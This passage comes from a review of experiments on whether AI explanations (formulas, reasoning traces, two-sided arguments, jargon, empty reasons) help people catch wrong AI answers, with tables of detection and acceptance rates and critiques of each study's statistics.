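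Information overload explains the uncorrected prices less well. The harm appeared in Experiment 4 even though the formula had only three numbers. If the amount of information were the cause, eight coefficients should also have done clearly more harm than two, but the harm did not differ significantly between them in the first two experiments.

Another possibility is that people learned the model's pricing rule, including its mistake. Someone who has read on ten practice screens that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may come to believe it. The researchers found a sign of this in a pilot for Experiment 3, where people who had seen the two-input formula gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction before they had seen that prediction. In the final version of Experiment 3, people gave those estimates before they could have learned the rule. The message in Experiment 4 would also have warned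 them against applying the rule blindly. This explanation therefore fits the results about as well as overload does, and the experiments don't show which is right.

The flat pay may also have affected the results. Participants received $1.00 to $2.50, depending on the experiment, and earned nothing extra for careful arithmetic. On the cost-benefit account, people with a stake in the answer might have used the eight coefficients better.

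These results support a practical lesson more firmly than any psychological explanation. Showing people a correct and complete formula did not help them notice where it failed, and sometimes made them worse at it. Asking people for their own estimate first, or pointing out the unusual case, seemed to prevent most of this harm. However, Experiment 3 changed several things at once, including shortening the practice and leaving people's first estimates on the screen.

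The formula was useful to the researchers themselves. They could see that the models added a lot to the predicted price for each bathroom, and they used this to design apartments that the models would misprice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that this would have been harder if the model had been hidden. Looking for a model's weak points in advance is a different job from pricing one apartment after another, and detail that helps with the first may distract from the second.

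A linear model also lacks much of what makes an AI explanation hard to check. The display was always faithful and never contained a wrong step, so participants only had to notice an absurd price. The apartment experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors like the wrong sign in the integral problem, which readers have to follow the working to find.

The participants were laypeople, so the results don't show what specialists would do with the same screen. An estate agent would probably find a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms strange whatever else the screen showed. Although there were 3,800 participants, the finding about mistakes comes from three apartments, all with the same flaw.

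### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

An explanation with eight coefficients is longer than one with two, and it also contains more ideas. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separated length from the number of ideas by varying one kind of complexity at a time. Its explanations were sets of if-then rules, supposedly from a machine learning system, describing which meals or medicines suited various imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on outside knowledge.

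Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation themselves, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or work out whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, how often the same condition came up, and the number of new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. In an invented example, "weary" might mean "sleepy and cold, or ill". Some versions named and defined each concept, and others spelled out the conditions each time.

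The table shows the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines (seconds) | Meals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's result | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Each condition repeated once more | +1.9 | +0.9 |

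A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repeated conditions could have been due to chance, and the effects of length passed the paper's strict test of significance in only one of the two settings.

Naming the concepts made people slower, although it shortened the rules. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The definitions added one to five lines, but at about a second per line, that explains only part of the delay. The rest may come from finding the definition, remembering it and going back to the rule. A term that readers already know might not cause this extra delay.

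No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of the study, also found that complexity had little effect on how often readers were right, though it made them slower and less satisfied. The closest to an exception in the later study was lower accuracy when each rule's result had more items. This appeared in both settings (p = 0.01 and p = 0.08), but neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

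This is reassuring only for readers who can and will take the extra time. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, which they think made the effects show up in response times. In their pilot studies, time limits and instructions to answer quickly greatly reduced accuracy. They also dropped people who failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of the 900 recruited. This removed workers rushing through for the money, but probably also some people who found the rules hardest to follow.

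The checking task was also narrower than checking an AI output usually is. Participants decided whether a recommendation followed from the rules in its explanation, and those rules were right by definition. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would notice a bad rule.

### The case for fuller explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) got the clearest result in favour of detail in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, picked artists those listeners liked, and then used 100 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no tests) to choose songs. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

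The explanations varied in "completeness", or how much of the system they covered, and "soundness", or how truthfully they described it. Soundness is closer to what faithfulness means for other AI explanations. The most sound version showed a sample of the real decision trees. The least sound version replaced all 100 trees with a single test on one property of the song, such as its loudness.

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the top four scores came from people given the most complete and most faithful explanations. The researchers had expected these explanations to overload people and a middle version to work best, but most people given the middle version scored near the bottom. People who saw the real decision trees without the overview, and so had faithful detail about only part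 of the system, also had some of the poorest scores.

Oversimplified explanations made people suspicious. The group that received complete but less faithful explanations gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up as the reason. The suspicion was justified, because the real system used many other properties.

Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The setting also favoured long explanations, because a researcher sat beside each participant and kept asking questions that gave them a reason to read. Even so, every participant at some point thought the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a complete list of its inputs.

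The main difference from the apartment experiments is that Kulesza and colleagues tested whether people understood the recommender but not whether they could catch a bad recommendation. The apartment experiments also tested understanding, by asking people to guess the model's prediction, and people guessed much better when they could see the two-input formula. But those who saw the formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake. Understanding can therefore improve while error correction gets worse, so the music study doesn't show that fuller explanations help people check outputs.

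### Fact-checking and more recent studies

Researchers have also tested explanations in a more everyday setting, fact-checking, where readers must judge claims about the world. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that explanations helped people form a suitable picture of the system and adjust their trust to the limitations they saw in it. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system for detecting disinformation and found that users considered the explanations useful and clear, but their performance did not consistently improve. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that published a summary of the study, raises the possibility that the explanations made users overconfident.

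The content of the added detail may matter more than the amount. *Show me the evidence* (2026) varied the type of explanation, the AI's stated certainty and whether its advice was correct, and found that evidence was central to how non-experts judged the AI's information. Participants tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had deliberately not identified them. These results fit the verification argument better than the idea that people simply prefer short or long explanations, because evidence gives readers something to compare with the claim.

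Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado varied the level of detail directly in *Explanations that backfire*. They gave 573 people either no explanation or an opaque, simple or detailed one for AI systems that ranked patients for treatment or forecast reoffending. They report that explainable AI can cause information overload. But they measured perceptions of fairness, trust and understanding, along with attitudes to using AI, rather than whether people caught errors, and people who feel overloaded may still catch them.

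Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested a similar idea with 32 people, who read about the data behind an AI system in summary or in detail, either all at once or in stages. Showing detail all at once did not reliably improve people's critiques of the system. The author presents disclosure in stages as the way to give readers depth without overwhelming them, but a study of 32 people can only be a first test of that.

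## Experiments with step-by-step reasoning from language models

Unlike the apartment formula, which had no wrong steps, reasoning written by a language model often contains mistakes that a careful reader might find, such as a wrong sign or a missing premise. Several groups have tested whether people find them, with results ranging from a clear benefit to slight harm.

### Longer and shorter explanations

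In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question asks whether the statement that freedom of speech is important in modern society assumes that free speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy. GPT-5 had written a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question, and participants judged whether the response was correct. In seven of the 15 responses, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong without changing the analysis, so the two no longer agreed.

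The researchers sorted the responses into thirds by length. The table gives estimates from their statistical model, with 95% intervals.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses caught | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| Correct responses accepted | 72% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot", but their evidence is thin. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so the result is not evidence about something as long as a ten-page derivation. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of two or three for each of the three lengths. The researchers did not write short, medium and long versions of the same response, so one medium response with an unusually obvious error could have produced much of the peak. The intervals are also wide, and the one for medium responses overlaps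 both of the others.

The low overall detection rate is harder to dismiss. Participants missed most of the errors, even though they earned $70 an hour and every wrong response came with an analysis that pointed to the opposite conclusion. Some did notice the contradiction, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three older language models answer exam and trivia questions. They prompted each model for explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. The 179 participants in this part of the study saw questions with the AI's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

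Most of these participants didn't know enough to judge the exam questions, so they may have taken length as a sign of competence. The effect on error-catching is less certain, because someone can feel more confident in an answer and still reject it. Steyvers and colleagues improved people's estimates by matching the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that answers with low probability came with hedged explanations. People's confidence then came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

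The exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues compared texts that differed much more in length. Participants who saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1 rejected 45% of its wrong answers, and those who saw a summary of at most 250 words rejected 48%. This small gap gives no reason to think that shortening a trace makes much difference.

### Persuasion and information

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates, who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

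The paper reports accuracy and the share of correct answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of that share and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. With the full trace, people therefore rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of wrong answers. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the signal detection formulas to these rates.

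| Shown with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 45% | 60.4% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 42% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

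Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". The figures for traces support only the first half of this. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made them more willing to accept answers, and their sensitivity had stayed at 0.19, they would have rejected about 30% of wrong answers instead of 45%. On these estimates, they also became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But none of the gain in accuracy came from catching errors, which matters most to a reviewer.

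Palod and colleagues also report that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust" over the baseline. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that definition it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the trace. They attribute the high baseline to the participants' limited knowledge.

All of these comparisons are imprecise. With about 100 wrong answers per condition, each rejection rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and somewhat more after accounting for the same person making several judgements. Another table in the paper gives the rejection rates as 46.0% with the trace and 45.8% without it, which removes the small drop. The gain in accuracy is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

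Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, and 36% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that they caught about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 78% when they didn't. However, they also rejected nearly half of the correct answers that came with a trace they found unhelpful.

Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have rated a trace unhelpful because they already thought the answer was wrong. Still, 56% of the traces rated unhelpful came with wrong answers, compared with 45% of those rated helpful. A confusing or unconvincing trace may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and tidying the trace could remove that sign.

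*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that explanations persuade. In a pre-registered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's responses came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer meant giving the right one.

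| Shown with Theta's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. It also seemed to satisfy them: when the answer was right and had no sources, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question without an explanation, but only 28% did with one. On wrong answers without sources, people took about ten seconds longer when they had an explanation. That is little time to read a paragraph of up to 180 words, so many people probably skimmed it.

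The detection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When participants saw only Theta's answer, they rejected 33% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. People who already hold a wrong belief will naturally accept a wrong answer that agrees with it, so these percentages shouldn't be read as typical of everyday questions.

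Sources worked better than explanations at reducing over-reliance, probably because they gave people evidence beyond Theta's own claims. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Among people who had sources for a wrong answer, those who clicked rejected it 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on outside an experiment. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 31.8% to 23.1%.

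### Arguments for and against

A one-sided argument doesn't help the reader find what is wrong with an answer. Palod and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek V3 write a two-sided explanation that gives the answer's merits and its possible faults. They compare this to peer review, in which a referee lists strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides.

People who saw both sides rejected 53% of wrong answers, the highest rate in the experiment and 11 points above the rate for one-sided arguments. They also rejected more correct answers, 32% instead of 25%. Their sensitivity was close to that of people who read the full trace, but their criterion was almost the same as with the answer alone. The two-sided text seems to have given readers about as much information as the trace without making them more willing to accept answers.

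The gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is about 1.6 standard errors, so the result needs repeating. The two-sided explanation and the summary both improved on the bare answer, for correct and wrong answers alike, though the summary did so by smaller margins. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with improving on both.

The objections appear whether or not the answer is right, as the sign error did in the integral problem, so a reader can't conclude from them that the answer is wrong. They are useful because they narrow the search. Checking one sign in the second integration by parts is much quicker than checking every line. But a reader who can't integrate by parts gains little from the hint and may reject a correct answer because the objection sounds serious.

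### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The main result in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had a short argument and four possible answers. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question and got six of the ten right. Students earned money for every question they got right.

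| Shown with the suggestion | Correct suggestions followed | Recovery from wrong suggestions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Recovery" means the student rejected the wrong suggestion and chose the right answer, which is harder than noticing that the suggestion is wrong. The share who rejected the suggestion must have been at least as high as the share who recovered. Students with the AI's explanation followed more of its good advice and recovered from more of its bad advice, so a general rise in trust can't explain both results.

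The study used only four wrong suggestions. With twenty students per condition, that makes 80 judgements in each, and recoveries improved from 22 to 38. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent, which they aren't quite. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery across the four conditions, but they give the same test statistic for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. They also had no group that worked without AI, so students might have done as well or better on the four misleading questions by themselves.

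Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with visual puzzles, in which people pick the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
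| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. On puzzles where the AI was wrong and the student had first disagreed with it, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. But they had already answered twice by then, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds again.

Another study gave 100 students the puzzles in a single stage. Students given written explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong suggestions, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, while those given probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the explanations may have done harm, but the study does not establish that they did.

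Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems. A student can compare a sentence about the LSAT passage directly with the passage, but has to translate "the number of triangles increases by one in each row" into shapes before checking it. This is plausible, but the researchers' instructions to the models could also explain the result. For the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 had to write one or two sentences about every option. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to justify only the answer it had chosen, in three or four lines. A student who doubted an LSAT suggestion could therefore read what the AI had written about each of the other options. The LSAT text was closer to a two-sided explanation, which may have mattered as much as the kind of problem.

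Accuracy was also 17 points higher with the AI's explanations than with those written by human experts. The experts' explanations of correct answers had at most two sentences, so excessive length can't account for the difference. Students rated the AI's explanations as clearer, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 3.70.

### Errors that readers see and errors they miss

Some mistakes are much easier to see than others, but the results so far don't distinguish between them. Park and colleagues gave each of 800 online workers a single moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Because each person saw only one case, nobody could learn from earlier cases what kind of flaw to expect.

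| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (9.6 to 19.8) |
| Missing step | 39.4% (32.6 to 46.6) |
| Contradiction | 69.0% (62.6 to 75.4) |
| Invented detail | 66.3% (59.5 to 72.6) |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to detect. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing it with the picture, but a missing step leaves no text to check. People are also used to filling gaps, because in ordinary conversation speakers leave out whatever seems obvious and listeners supply it without asking whether it is true.

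The 39% figure may be a little unfair to the participants. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps they removed may have seemed too obvious to need stating. The question was also about a "factual or logical error", and participants may have noticed a gap without counting it as either.

Even so, missing steps had worse consequences. In 27.5% of these cases, the participant missed the flaw and also reported high trust in the AI or high agreement with its verdict, about twice the rate for the other flaws. Across all types of flaw, participants who missed the flaw trusted the AI about as much as those who read sound reasoning.

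Missing steps also seem to be common. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasoning that six models that process images and text gave for 200 scenarios. It found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the model, and far fewer contradictions and invented facts. Two human checkers agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample. If the same holds in other fields, experiments that plant contradictions or invented facts will overstate how well people check reasoning.

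Language models that checked the reasoning had the same weakness. A model told to look for errors in general found 31% of the omissions. When told to look for omissions specifically, it found 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound reasoning. People might respond to a checklist in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

Tone also affected how often participants flagged errors. The researchers swapped a few words to make some of the reasoning hedged ("might", "perhaps") and some confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged, 47.0% of neutral and 40.5% of confident reasoning. These percentages average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw, so they appear to include sound reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to flag anything, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from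 bad. The effect was largest for missing steps. It also lends some support to the theory that authoritative language discourages checking, since the edits changed little except how sure the AI sounded.

Contradictions were the easiest flaw for these participants to detect, but they were much less noticeable in other experiments. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. The contradiction apparently helped, but seven in ten people still gave the wrong answer. The errors that Friedman and colleagues planted in their study were also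 contradictions, and participants missed most of them.

One likely reason is that people had to answer different questions. Park and colleagues asked about errors in the reasoning. In the other two experiments, people judged or gave an answer, which they could do without reading the reasoning closely. Another experiment that asked people to find the faulty step got much better results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound reasoning. But the reasoning had only about four steps, and the layout also affected the results. The four experiments differ in so many ways that the effect of the question remains a guess.

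Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions in their explanations, which were short and needed no special knowledge. They warn that in a long, specialised text, a contradiction may have little or no effect because readers can't see that the two statements conflict. For example, a reader without medical training won't notice the contradiction in a report that calls a patient "anuric" (producing almost no urine) on page 1 and gives a normal urine output on page 3.

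### What could reconcile the results

Three of the experiments compared an answer alone with the same kind of answer plus an explanation, and reported results separately for right and wrong answers.

| Study and task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67% → 78% | 22% → 17% |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems (full trace) | 61% → 76% | 47% → 45% |
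| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

In all the studies, explanations led people to accept more correct answers. The results differ only on whether they also led people to accept more wrong ones, which suggests looking for what makes a faulty explanation easy to recognize as wrong in one task and convincing in another.

One possible factor, suggested by the verification argument, is whether the reader can check the text against the question itself. An LSAT passage contains everything needed to answer the question, so a student can check each sentence of the explanation against it. The factual questions came with no evidence, so a participant who read that skin has a certain water content had to trust Theta or click on a source. This is also consistent with the benefit from sources.

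Having the evidence on the screen can't be enough, though. The shapes in the visual puzzles were in plain view, and the exam problems stated everything a skilled solver would need, but readers still had to do difficult work to connect the explanation with the evidence. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, people missed most of the errors even though the questions were short, verbal and self-contained, much like those on the LSAT. But that study had no condition without an explanation, so it doesn't show that the analysis failed to help. Participants could have done even worse with the bare conclusion.

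The reader's knowledge is another candidate. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem before showing them the AI's answer.

| Accuracy when the participant said | Answer only | Summary | Full trace | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
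| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best without the long explanations, while people with partial knowledge seemed to gain the most from them. This doesn't fit well with the idea that specialists benefit most from detail. People who know the answer may do worse with long explanations because they need only compare their answer with the AI's, and a long argument can only lead them to abandon it. The top row may also be noise, because few participants claimed to know an answer. For example, the 61.5% could be 8 correct judgements out of 13.

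The kind of error probably matters too, but the studies are hard to compare on this point. Kim and colleagues had an AI argue for wrong answers that they had chosen, Friedman and colleagues changed conclusions by hand, and the other two teams used mistakes the models had made themselves. In the three studies compared above, only Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by a flaw in the explanation, and the only flaw they sorted by was self-contradiction. A wrong LSAT explanation might have contained a visible misreading of the passage, while a wrong factual explanation might have left out the fact that would have settled the question.

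What an explanation covers may matter more than any of these. The largest gains in catching errors came with the LSAT explanations, which discussed every option, and the two-sided explanations, which included objections. The puzzle rationales and the one-sided arguments defended a single answer, and neither improved detection. Cohen and colleagues could easily test this by repeating the LSAT experiment without the sentences about the options the AI rejected. The explanations would be much shorter, and if recovery fell back towards 27.5%, the deleted sentences must have produced most of the gain.

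## Experiments on jargon, formulas and numbers

Vocabulary is easier to isolate than length. An experimenter can rewrite a plain sentence in technical terms at about the same length, or insert a technical phrase that adds nothing to the argument. Psychologists have done both, but mostly to measure how good people think an explanation is, rather than whether they notice errors in it.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

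The best-known study is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* by Weisberg and colleagues (2008). Participants read about a psychological finding, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their knowledge, and rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations also contained irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobes. The first experiment had 81 novices, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The second had 22 students on a neuroscience course, and the third had 48 experts.

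Adding neuroscience to explanations led novices and students to rate them higher, especially when the explanations were bad. It didn't raise experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes later studies by Weisberg's group that come closer to testing whether people can spot a bad explanation. People who compared a good explanation with a bad one usually picked the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Another of these studies found that any reference to the brain had an effect, even without jargon, so part of the effect may come from the prestige of brain science rather than from difficult words. The effect may also be weaker for other kinds of judgement. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that neuroscience had only a modest impact on whether people thought someone with an addiction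 had free will.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested the effect of adding a formula. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one of the abstracts from an unrelated mathematics paper, which announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Participants tended to judge the research as better when the abstract included this sentence. According to Washington Monthly's summary, people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences were more impressed when the sentence was included, but those with degrees in mathematics and the sciences were not.

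Eriksson's sentence was nonsense, so readers who recognised this should have rated the abstract lower. The higher ratings suggest that many readers without mathematical training either missed the problem or gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. The ratings don't show how many, because Eriksson asked about the quality of the research, not about errors.

### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

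Other researchers had found that jargon puts readers off. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tried to reconcile the two sets of findings with nine preregistered experiments on 6,698 people. They had presented three of these experiments in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*.

The explanations answered questions such as why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was only that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. A second version added the phrase "specifically, changing base excision repair". A third replaced some of the plain wording with "base excision repair", which kept the length at 10 to 15 words. Other participants read partial explanations, or complete ones that covered each step from the candle to the cancer. Everyone rated how satisfying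 the explanations were, from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the published model estimates.

| Explanation | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Partial | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. This happened even when the jargon version was no longer than the plain one, so length can't be the whole cause. Jargon that replaced plain words made the partial and complete explanations less satisfying, and it made explanations of every kind harder to understand. Comprehensibility ratings for complete explanations fell from 5.23 to 4.40.

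People's ratings separated good explanations from bad ones less when the explanations contained jargon, and this is the result that matters most for checking. Without jargon, people rated complete explanations 1.59 points higher than circular ones. With jargon, whether added or substituted, the difference was only about 0.8 points. These figures come from separate groups of participants, but all of them read about the same three topics.

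Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In another experiment, 1,014 people also rated how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for both circular and complete explanations, so perceived expertise doesn't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

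Readers weren't learning anything from the technical terms, either. When the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", readers still found circular explanations with the invented words more satisfying than plain ones. The result held when the researchers made the explanations look like social media posts and removed a question that drew attention to the jargon.

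Two simple tasks reduced the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. In one experiment, people answered a follow-up question whose proper answer required information from the complete explanation. In another, they wrote their own explanation. The published estimates imply that the advantage fell from about 0.96 to 0.55 points after the question, and from about 1.09 to 0.54 points after the writing. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, visible coefficients did no measurable harm to people who had already made their own estimates.

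Writing an explanation also gave people a better idea of what they knew. People who read jargon but left it out of their own explanations could not predict, before writing, how highly others would rate those explanations (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, the correlation was 0.16, which is still weak. A reviewer who feels able to judge a technical explanation could therefore get a better idea of how well they understand it by trying to restate it.

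### Jargon can also make people resist

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock et al., 2019) reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made texts about new technologies harder to process. People who read the jargon resisted persuasion more, saw greater risks in the technologies and supported them less. These results need not contradict the effect with circular explanations, because someone can find a text satisfying as an explanation without wanting to support the technology it describes.

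Resistance helps a reviewer only if it is greater when the output is wrong, and AI explanations can also lower trust in sound systems. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, people who received full explanations trusted a trustworthy system less than people who received none. The paper's suggestion that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust is speculative.

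*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes an "easiness effect", in which readers of simplified science overestimate how well they understand the subject. Plain explanations may therefore make people too confident, so an experiment that compares them with technical ones also needs a group that sees only the answer.

### Bare numbers and empty reasons

Training protected readers from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience and by Eriksson's equation, but it may not protect them from an AI system's numbers. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported that people with technical knowledge of computing responded to AI explanations differently from other people, and proposed comparing the two groups. Ehsan and colleagues did so in *The Who in XAI*, where some explanations were only numbers from the system's calculations. People with and without AI training both trusted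 the numbers more than they should have. Those with training tended to take the numbers as a sign of an underlying logic, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant, while those without it tended to think that a system they couldn't follow must be intelligent.

These results may be compatible. A neuroscientist can see that a remark about the frontal lobes is irrelevant, but an AI specialist shown a row of unlabelled numbers knows only that real systems produce such numbers, and can't tell whether these ones support the decision.

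Numbers can also lead people to wrong answers. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three preregistered studies with 3,193 people, in which numbers led people to calculate when a problem needed no mathematics. In an invented example, someone asked "A pen costs $2 and a notebook costs $3. Ana buys a pen. How much does she spend?" might answer $5. People gave fewer correct answers as the numerical demands of the problems increased. The participants were solving problems, not checking explanations, but a reviewer who starts redoing the sums in an explanation could similarly forget to ask whether the sums are relevant.

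A "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but no content. The name comes from a study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978), in which someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies". For a larger job, 24% agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42% when given the real one. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when the job was larger.

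In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) report that people trusted a nutrition app about as much with placebic (empty) explanations as with real ones. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation have the same effect.

### False explanations of news headlines

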